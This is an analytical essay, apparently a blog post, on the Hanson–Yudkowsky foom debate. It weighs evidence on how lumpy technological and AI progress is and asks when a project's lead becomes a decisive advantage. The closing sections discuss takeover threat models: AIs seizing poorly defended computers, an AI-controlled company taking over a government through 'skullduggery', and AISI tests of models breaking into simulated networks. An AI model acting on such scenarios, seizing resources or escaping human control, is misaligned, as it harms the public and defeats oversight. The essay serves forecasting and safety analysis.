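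It seems more likely than Hanson allowed that fields with similar citation curves differ in the size of their real advances. The passage he quoted from the *Science* review also describes a model in which a paper attracts new citations partly because it already has many. Scientists in every field find papers by following other people's references, which could produce similar curves regardless of the size of the advances. The model also includes a term for each paper's own appeal, so citations don't depend only on earlier citations. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson partly acknowledged this caveat, saying that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations do not reflect.

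Another limitation of citations is that an advance a company keeps secret receives none. This limitation matters more for foom, which depends on secrecy.

### What inventions earn

Hanson also suggested that data on patent values might be more relevant than citations, but such data already existed and fit his claim poorly.

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compiled eight datasets on the earnings of inventions and young technology companies. For the largest set of patents, they used surveys and interviews to estimate the value of 772 German inventions whose owners had applied for patents in 1977 and paid to renew them for the full term. The table gives the share of total value that went to the top tenth in each dataset.

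| Data | Number of cases | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| German patents, German inventions | 772 | 88% |
| German patents, American inventions | 222 | 81–85% |
| Harvard's licensed patents | 118 | 84% |
| Six universities' licensed patents | 350–466 a year | 92–93% |
| Venture capital investments, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% |
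| New drugs, 1970s and early 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% |

All these shares are higher than the citation curve's 44 percent. A lognormal that gave the top tenth 88 percent would have a log-variance of about 6, and its top hundredth would hold more than half of the total. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded that people who run public technology programs should expect many failures and judge the programs by their few big successes. They also found that even a large portfolio of projects is risky, because so much depends on whether it happens to include one of the very large successes.

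Scherer and colleagues also fitted the rule N = kV^(−a), where N is the number of inventions worth at least V. If a is 1, doubling V halves N, so each band of values (say, one to two million dollars, then two to four million) contributes the same total. If a is below 1, the higher bands contribute more. For the most valuable of the six universities' patents, a was between 0.61 and 0.65. At 0.65, each band's total value is about 27 percent more than that of the band below it, so most of the value is near the top. The exponent a was above 1 only for drugs.

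If "value" means what an innovation earns, Hanson's claim is wrong for patents and doubtful for drugs. He has several possible replies, some of them good.

Earnings are a poor measure of technical progress. A product that is slightly better than its rivals may take most of a market, and its patent will then earn a lot even though the technical advance was modest. Comparisons between fields also depend on what is counted. Scherer and colleagues suggest that drugs look less unequal partly because several patents often protect one drug. This makes it hard to tell whether fields really differ or whether people just count different things in each.

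Large rewards can also build up gradually. In the sample of 110 technology companies, an investor who set aside $1,000 for each in 1983 would have had about $535,000 by the end of 1995, nearly two fifths of it from Adobe, Amgen and Concord Computing. But the companies' share prices moved roughly at random from month to month, and the companies were much closer together in value in 1987 than in 1995. Many modest gains and losses, multiplied together, are enough to produce a few very large companies. This gives some support to Hanson's argument against sudden leaps, though share prices follow investors' expectations and are only loosely connected to individual innovations.

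I think Hanson's best reply would be that the top tenth of a million innovations is still a hundred thousand, far more than one small team is likely to produce. Even on the very unequal curve that matches the German patents, the most valuable of a million innovations would hold only about 1 percent of the total value. But if a field needed only a thousand innovations, the top one would hold about a quarter. His conclusion therefore depends on both how many separate advances powerful AI requires and how unequal they are, and we can't determine that from patents or citations.

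### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Citations and earnings measure innovation only indirectly. Another approach is to track how well technologies performed over time and see how often their performance jumped. In the 2019 interview, Hanson recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. AI Impacts, the group that interviewed him, researches how AI is likely to develop and was then collecting many more such records.

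AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

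They examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC;
- the steamship *Great Eastern*;
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866);
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles into the air;
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919;
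- the George Washington Bridge;
- nuclear weapons;
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957;
- a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

Nuclear weapons are the most striking of the ten. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly seven thousand years of progress at the old rate. It is not clear that they made explosions any cheaper at first.

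On average, large robust jumps supplied 14 percent of the progress in a trend. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the typical figure is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately surveyed 50 technologies, found 12 with big discontinuities, and guessed that perhaps 4 would meet the stricter standard, though even that might be too many. This is the best support for Hanson in any of the data. Still, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, and in the trends that had at least one, they supplied 38 percent of the progress.

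The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that British warships had been following.

The jumps were most frequent in single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, which people rarely maximize for their own sake. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large jump. The first telegraph cable shows the difference. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Hanson can reasonably say that general usefulness, which is what matters for taking over an economy, has tended to grow more smoothly than the records that make headlines.

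The transatlantic flight is harder for him to explain away. As in Fermi's reactor, small steps produced a sudden change once they crossed a threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for sixteen years, mostly through ordinary improvements, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the whole way. The first plane that could was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Missiles overtook planes in much the same way, and Grace points out that people who had watched both trends could have predicted the jump.

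## How lumpy has AI progress been?

In 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a real system, AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind had built to learn the board game Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and studied no human games. After three days of practice, it played better than any human.

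Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as support for his side. As he remembered the 2008 debate, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialized parts from many companies to matter more than architecture. But AlphaGo Zero was trained without the human Go knowledge built up over centuries, and one laboratory built it with a simple design. Yudkowsky also stressed that within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them, and no program had to redesign itself. He hadn't expected such fast progress either, and he admitted he had lost money betting against it.

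At first he called the program "an element of evidence", but in a later podcast he called it strong evidence against Hanson. Hanson replied that one big research gain shouldn't much change estimates of how big such gains usually are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how big earthquakes usually are. He added that two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

The earthquake comparison works because seismologists can compare a new earthquake with a long record of past ones. When people disagree about the distribution itself, one large event can change their estimates considerably. Suppose, using made-up rates, that someone gives a 20 percent chance to a lumpy view of AI, on which a gain like AlphaGo Zero happens about once in five years, and 80 percent to a smooth view, on which it happens once in twenty. A big gain in a given year is then four times as likely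 on the lumpy view, so seeing one should raise the probability of that view from 20 percent to 50. A second big gain the next year should raise it to 80. Hanson's reply holds only if his view already predicted about as many big gains as Yudkowsky's did, and he thinks it did. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he agreed that AlphaGo was a lump that didn't fit perfectly even progress, but said that it fit the previous seventy years of computer innovation.

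He also doubted that success at Go was much evidence of general ability. Computers have long had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list, and most useful software combines many of them. Go suits a simple tool unusually well because its rules are fully known and a program can generate as much practice as it needs. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and answered that humans had still needed centuries to learn the game. Later language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so discarding human knowledge did not turn out to be a general method for building AI.

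Hanson never specified how big the second big gain had to be or how soon it had to follow, so whether it has arrived depends on what counts as one. Under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo later commented that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a standard design and a lot of computing power beat more specialized programs. But judging by famous systems will always make progress look lumpy, because people remember the systems that surprised them. It is better to take a long stretch of progress and work out which innovations produced it.

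### What made training more efficient

Early attempts to measure how lumpy AI progress has been favored Hanson. In 2013 Katja Grace, who later led a study of sudden jumps in technology, examined several decades of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes her finding that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve. Better algorithms had contributed about 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace warned that the areas people choose to measure are probably the ones that improve fastest.

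Researchers usually measure progress in language models by how much computing a new method saves. A method that matches an older one's performance with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold gain. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that the improvements between 2012 and 2023 together made training about 22,000 times as efficient.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Their effects also overlapped, so all of them together, including the change of network design, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.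 Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison at different scales. Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads a text one piece at a time. The transformer replaced it, and its advantage grew with the size of the training run. To reach a fairly easy level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer, and to reach a harder level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10^22 operations, the trend for notable models in 2023, although the largest training runs that year were far bigger. This gives the breakdown below. Because gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain, so two tenfold gains in a row would count as half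 each.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

If this is right, one innovation accounted for almost three quarters of eleven years of progress, which is much lumpier than Hanson had led people to expect. The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a long tail of small innovations may explain part of the difference. Even if small innovations explained all of it, the top two changes would still account for about 72 percent of the progress.

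The weak point is the extrapolation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations. Reaching the scale of real training runs means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The survey also describes an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold for a somewhat larger training run, so the total clearly depends heavily on the details. The ranking of the changes seems more reliable. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope between the two designs by 25 percent in each direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale nearly as carefully as transformers, which may make the old design look worse than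 it was.

Economists have started to build on the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scales as conclusively shown, which overstates the evidence. It also works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithm quality would not make AI arbitrarily more capable without more computers.

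The transformer was a large innovation, but its effect was gradual. These estimates put the gain at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundredfold by 2023, mostly because training runs kept getting bigger. The computing used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Nobody who had the idea in 2017 could have obtained the whole gain that year, even in secret. A small team might not have recognized the idea's importance, since an innovation like this can look modest in a small experiment. This counts against the version of foom in which a tiny project finds one great trick, even though the transformer itself was lumpy enough to suit Yudkowsky's argument.

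It also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous, because the rate depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who adopts a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, and then trains bigger and bigger models with it without inventing anything new. The developer's algorithms improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but when measured against an ordinary transformer, they stay twice as good and show no improvement over time.

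### Data as well as design

Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, which may be the bigger part of recent progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data increased efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes increased it 3.7-fold.

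This result fits Hanson's view. Improving a collection of web text means extracting the text more cleanly, filtering out junk, and testing which pages help, which is close to his idea of getting lots of details right. The gains were not perfectly steady, though. The Pile, a well-known collection, did worse on these benchmarks than the one before it, probably because its legal opinions, patents and computer code are of little use for everyday multiple-choice questions.

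The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, so it leaves out the transformer, which appeared in 2017 and is the biggest item in the other table. They also used at most 10^19 operations per training run, and they suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. And they don't think efficiency was the main benefit of the newer recipes. Many of the changes kept very large training runs from breaking down, which made it possible to use more computing, and that benefit hardly shows up in tests on small models.

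By their yearly figures, the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. So improvements seem to overlap here, as they did in the other study, and combining separately reported gains will overstate how much progress many small innovations make.

Nobody has a firm figure for the overall speed of progress. Published estimates in the Epoch AI survey range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The survey's author guesses about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Most of the published estimates leave out the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has been.

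### The trend up to December 2026

If one innovation had suddenly transformed AI, the abilities of the best models should show a jump. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score to date has risen without any great leap. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested which best predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers) to work through a problem at length before they answer.

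A change in the speed of progress is an unusual kind of lump, because progress doesn't jump on any single day. Still, two years at double speed produce as much progress as four years at the old speed. If one idea caused the doubling, it was a big idea, and its benefits took time to appear, as the transformer's did.

Individual models have been months ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' study of past technologies counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress. A five-month lead may still be valuable to a company in a race, but it is far smaller than the jump nuclear weapons made.

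A second acceleration has since occurred, this time at Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's research from the inside, and AP (2026) summarized the result as development running about twice as fast as a year earlier. The usual explanation is that AI systems now do much of the work. That would be recursive improvement, which Yudkowsky and Drexler both expected in some form, and it would not require any large innovation.

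The blogger nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), offered another explanation in November 2026. On this account, the acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models made up most of the frontier at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, and nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reasoning training caused both accelerations but reached Anthropic later. That would mean one large innovation spread, whereas the usual reading is that one large innovation was followed by a feedback loop.

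METR estimates that AI accounts for 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up, which supports the feedback loop. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the computing available for experiments. If AI doubles effective labor alone, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the rate of progress, a company must also double its computing, and it has good reason to buy more once its researchers are more productive. Outsiders will find this hard to settle because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

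*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, has since added a curve of how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training, in reply to a similar curve from OpenAI. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, though computing is still perhaps the most important resource for research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), cites Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. It also reports that an unreleased model from November scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

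These statements make it harder to explain the latest progress the way Gundlach and colleagues explain progress up to 2023. An old innovation keeps producing further gains only while training runs keep growing. If recent gains came mostly from algorithms, in runs of fairly modest size, then researchers must have been finding new ones. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, which mostly leaves out the growing benefit of old ideas. So the progress that companies now measure probably comes from new ideas. Only the companies know whether those are a few big ideas or thousands of small ones.

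### Smooth progress and sudden success

Small steps can add up to a sudden change, as they did with Fermi's reactor and the first transatlantic flight. A commenter on Hanson's 2018 post gave the first nuclear bomb as another example. None of the many small improvements behind it produced a working bomb alone, but together they took the yield from nothing to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT.

AI now has its own example of lumpy progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI systems can break into them without help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no way in deliberately left by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*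 (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 runs out of 12. A real company would be harder to break into, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start.

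Small gains in reliability can produce a result like that without a large innovation between one model and the next. Suppose an attack takes thirty steps, all of which must work. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the attack about 4 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed about 21 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 74 percent. This arithmetic is too simple, because real attackers can back up and try another route, but any long task judged pass or fail only at the end will behave somewhat like this.

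Sudden success at a task is poor evidence for lumpy innovation, because steady progress can also produce it when ability reaches the threshold the task requires. This weakens Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo, since beating a professional at Go has such a threshold. But smooth innovation also gives less protection against surprises than Hanson's argument suggests. Doing AI research without human help could well have a similar threshold, and a project that reaches it a few months before any other may gain more than its small lead on an index would imply.

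### Hanson's century

Hanson has also used low lumpiness to argue about when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2019 interview, he thought it was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

The first part concerns how sure anyone can be about when AI will arrive. If AI will come from one enormous discovery, and the average wait for that discovery is two hundred years, then it has about a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year, including next year. Hanson agrees that this would justify some preparation now. If AI needs a great many small discoveries, the early and late ones average out, so the total time might differ from the expected time by 10 percent, but not by much more.

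Hanson's reasoning holds for innovations of equal size. If AI takes n of them, arriving at random, the typical error in the total is about 1/√n, so his 10 percent corresponds to a hundred innovations. The error is larger when innovations vary in size. If their sizes follow a lognormal distribution, the progress made by the expected date has a typical error of √(e^(σ²)/n), where σ² is the log-variance. With a hundred innovations that vary as much as scientific citations do (a log-variance of 1.3), the error is about 19 percent. With a log-variance of 4, which is still less than that of the German patents, the error is about 74 percent, so an early arrival would be less surprising.

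Hanson based his figure of two hundred years on asking AI researchers how far their own specialties had come in the past twenty years. If a specialty has come a tenth of the way in that time, the rest will take another 180 years at the same pace. He trusts these answers more than answers about when human-level AI will arrive, because people remember the obstacles when they think about a problem they know well. He also noticed that in one survey, researchers gave a much later date for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything, which is a reason to doubt both dates.

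The problem with Hanson's forecast is the pace it assumes. He did say that past experience would stop being a guide if conditions changed, and they have. Suppose 180 years of work remain at the old pace, and the pace then doubles every two years. The work would be finished in about twelve years, even if every innovation along the way were tiny. A forecast of a century could therefore fail completely even if progress were never lumpy.

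As of December 2026, Hanson's forecast looks likely to fail. It isn't strictly false yet, because AI systems still can't do everything people do. But in 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to meet a researcher with broad experience who thought AI was almost there, and AI systems now speed up AI research and break into networks that security experts built to keep them out. Progress would have to slow down extraordinarily for the remaining abilities to take another ninety years. Hanson's record on more specific questions is better. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the smaller predictions the two men made in their debate and finds Hanson slightly ahead.

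### Is the big lump still to come?

The evidence so far concerns innovations that people have already made. Someone could accept it and still expect a lump if they think nobody has found the central idea yet. In 2019, Hanson imagined an opponent arguing that past research may have found only small things because it "wasn't looking at the essential parts of intelligence".

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might work more like the brain, argued for something like this in 2025. He doubts that language models will ever do everything people can do. He expects the systems that eventually do so to use a different method, closer to how the human brain learns, and thinks its core is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks much the same throughout, yet it handles vision, speech and planning, which suggests one general learning procedure more than thousands of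 special tools. If so, the new approach might look unimpressive for years and then go from irrelevant to superhuman with very little further work, perhaps in a small group with modest computers.

The record of language models can't refute this, because Byrnes agrees that the jump won't come from language models, but it does give some indirect reasons for doubt. The transformer is the closest AI has come to a simple central idea, and computers had to grow for years before it produced a gain of several hundredfold. A brain-like method might be different, since a brain runs on very little power and learns from far less text than a language model. But each year it would start further behind. In 2015, a system that went from nothing to human level would have had no competition, but in 2030 it will have to overtake language models that are already doing research and may well help other people find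 the same idea.

Hanson thinks the lumpiness of AI progress depends on how many parts intelligence has. If it has only ten, each must be big and finding one would be a great event, but if it has a hundred thousand, none can be big. He suspects that people who expect ten are thinking of a mathematician like John von Neumann, whose brilliance doesn't look like the sum of a hundred thousand small advantages. He has said that an important difference in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates would change his mind, but he still doesn't think there is one.

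## When does a lump, or a lead, become a decisive advantage?

A large innovation doesn't make its owner powerful if every rival has it a month later. A project can also pull far ahead without one, for instance if it has much more money than its rivals. Hanson allowed for both possibilities in a 2008 post, one of those that he and Yudkowsky collected. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawn mower or cell phone, and asked how much better the best product would be than the second best or the average. "Lumpy design" is only one of the fifteen factors he listed that could affect this gap.

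### What spreads competitors apart

| Factor | How it works | Gap between competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Resource differences | Some firms have more to spend | Wider |
| Cumulative advantage | Past wins make the next win easier | Wider |
| Grabbing first | Something valuable is cheap to seize and defend | Wider |
| Effort | Firms work longer, or spend more, before anyone compares them | Wider |
| Lumpy design | A few crucial choices decide quality | Wider |
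| Legal barriers | Firms can't share standards, information or inputs | Wider |
| Sensitivity to quality | Buyers desert a product that is slightly worse | Wider |
| Network effects | Users want whatever other users have | Wider |
| Number of competitors | The best is closer to the second best but further above the average | Mixed |
| Sharing deals | Firms own parts of each other, so they mind losing less and tell each other more | Mixed |
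| Interdependence | Firms buy from each other, so suppliers gain when the winner does | Narrower |
| Leaks | Rivals copy the best | Narrower |
| Shared standards | Rivals can use what leaks | Narrower |
| Antitrust | Society stops a few firms from winning too much | Narrower |
| Many niches | Different firms survive in different places | Narrower |

Hanson applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but the winners from farming and industry ended up much closer to everyone else. He attributed the difference mainly to leaks, helped by shared standards, and thought it was a good sign for the future.

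Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it. He thought competitors would end up further apart if their designs were very different, or if their output quickly became their own input, which he called "recursivity". He gave most weight to recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he believed explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. He also expected less sharing among competitors who want different things, or who think they are racing for a single great prize. He distinguished resources that many can use at once, such as a good design, from those that only one can hold, such as poorly defended computers that an AI can seize and keep other AIs from using. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason for AI systems to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

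### How far luck can carry a project

When progress comes from many small innovations, gaps between projects tend to be small because differences in innovation size average out. Suppose several projects each make n innovations, with all sizes drawn independently from the same distribution, and each project's progress is the sum of its innovations' sizes. The standard deviation of progress across projects, as a fraction of average progress, is then the coefficient of variation of one innovation's size (its standard deviation divided by its mean) divided by √n. For a lognormal distribution with log-variance σ², the coefficient of variation is √(e^(σ²) − 1).

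| Sizes of innovations | Spread with 100 innovations | Spread with 10,000 innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-variance 1.3, as for citations | 16% | 1.6% |
| Log-variance 4 (log standard deviation 2) | 73% | 7% |

If the projects have all worked for ten years, a spread of 16 percent equals about twenty months of work, and a spread of 1.6 percent about two. The size of the lead also depends on the number of competitors, as Hanson's list implies. With two evenly matched projects, the better one leads by slightly more than the spread on average. With ten, the best leads the second best by only about half the spread, though it leads the average project by one and a half times the spread.

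This is the strongest form of Hanson's argument, and it works even if innovations are quite unequal, provided there are enough of them. But it depends on three assumptions that don't hold for AI.

One assumption is that the projects share nothing. If 90 of every 100 innovations are public and all the projects use them, the projects can differ only in the other ten, and the spread in the first row falls from 16 percent to 5 percent. The smaller spread supports Hanson's position.

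The model also assumes that the projects are equal. Averaging over many innovations evens out luck but not differences in resources. If one project can make 20 percent more innovations than its rivals, and each makes around ten thousand, it will almost certainly finish about 20 percent ahead. If progress took only a few large innovations, a poorer rival might get lucky. Small innovations therefore make a garage team less likely to win by luck, and the richest project more predictably the winner.

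Finally, the model adds innovations up, whereas gains in AI multiply and help produce further gains. By one estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that improvement came from a hundred innovations that varied in size as much as papers vary in citations, a project one standard deviation ahead would be about five times as efficient as the average project. With ten thousand innovations, it would be only 18 percent more efficient.

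Feedback can widen the gap further. In the growth equation dy/dt = my^p, a project that starts 16 percent ahead stays 16 percent ahead if p is 1, but if p is 2, it will be more than three times as large as the follower by the time the follower has grown fivefold. This example involves no large innovations and no luck after the start.

### What a lead is worth

The value of a lead also depends on how fast everything is growing. If output or ability doubles every d months, a project t months ahead of the next one has 2^(t/d) times as much.

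| Lead | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.004 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.01 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 1.05 | 16 | 4,096 |

A six-month lead hardly matters at the speed of the industrial economy. But if output doubled every month, which is within the range Hanson forecasts for the next economy, the same lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 64, even if growth were perfectly smooth.

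In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued along these lines that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. The argument, which he later restated in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, goes roughly as follows:

1. In a "soft takeoff", AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast.
2. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everybody else in technology could probably have conquered the world.
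3. When progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough.
4. Leads of that length are fairly common today.
5. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years the takeoff lasts.

For the second step, he pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. For the fifth, he argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because they still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

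Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require one project to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, though Hanson's seems to. Suppose the world publishes 900 ideas, the leader keeps 50 more to itself, and its closest rival keeps 20. The leader is ahead of everybody, with 950 ideas to the rival's 920, even though it found only a small fraction of all the ideas.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that this leaves out trade. Most firms rely on private innovations they buy from other firms, and a project that sells nothing can't keep buying computers and everything else it needs. In a booming economy, investors who could fund such a project one year would be too poor to fund it a few years later. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he didn't think a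 company could do it.

Another commenter noted that a firm can sell the use of an innovation without revealing it, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies do the same when they sell answers from models they keep on their own computers. This weakens Hanson's claim that a secretive team must give up the income from its discoveries, because the team can earn a good part of that income while keeping them secret.

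The size of the project also matters. One critic observed that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the whole. The leading companies are now much bigger. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so Anthropic's revenue would have to double ten or eleven times to match it. Even 64 times its present revenue would be only about 4 percent of world output.

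Kokotajlo didn't think income was the right measure. His example was Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's people and wealth, and ruled it three years later. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, so the case is better evidence that a small group can take control of a large society's resources than that a technological lead can make up for a lack of resources. Kokotajlo also suggested that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910. A commenter similarly objected that Germany's tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them.

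### The mistake about time

Kokotajlo later withdrew the core of the argument because of a mistake that he believed none of his critics had caught. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and the field produces 100 a year, so rivals need three years to catch up. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same lead lasts less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

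He compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a highway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This happens when each project relies entirely on its own ideas. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

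The same correction applies to the table of leads. At one doubling every fifteen years, a six-month lead is a thirtieth of a doubling. If growth speeds up to one doubling a month and the leader's private advantage stays a thirtieth of a doubling, the lead shrinks to one day and the leader is still only about 2 percent ahead. The factor of 64 requires a lead that stays six months long while everything accelerates, which means most of the acceleration has to come from inside each project.

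Hanson in effect expects most of the acceleration to come from outside any single project and to speed up all of them. Yudkowsky's recursivity is acceleration that a project generates by improving itself. Neither kind requires large innovations, so both Hanson and Yudkowsky can be right about their size.

Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was within reach after the correction. He guessed that one company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also thought a company, perhaps already under the control of AI systems it had built or bought, might take over a government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". His 30 percent estimate is only a judgment, but it is a more useful threshold than half of the world's innovation, and a single company could plausibly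 reach it.

### Leads in 2026

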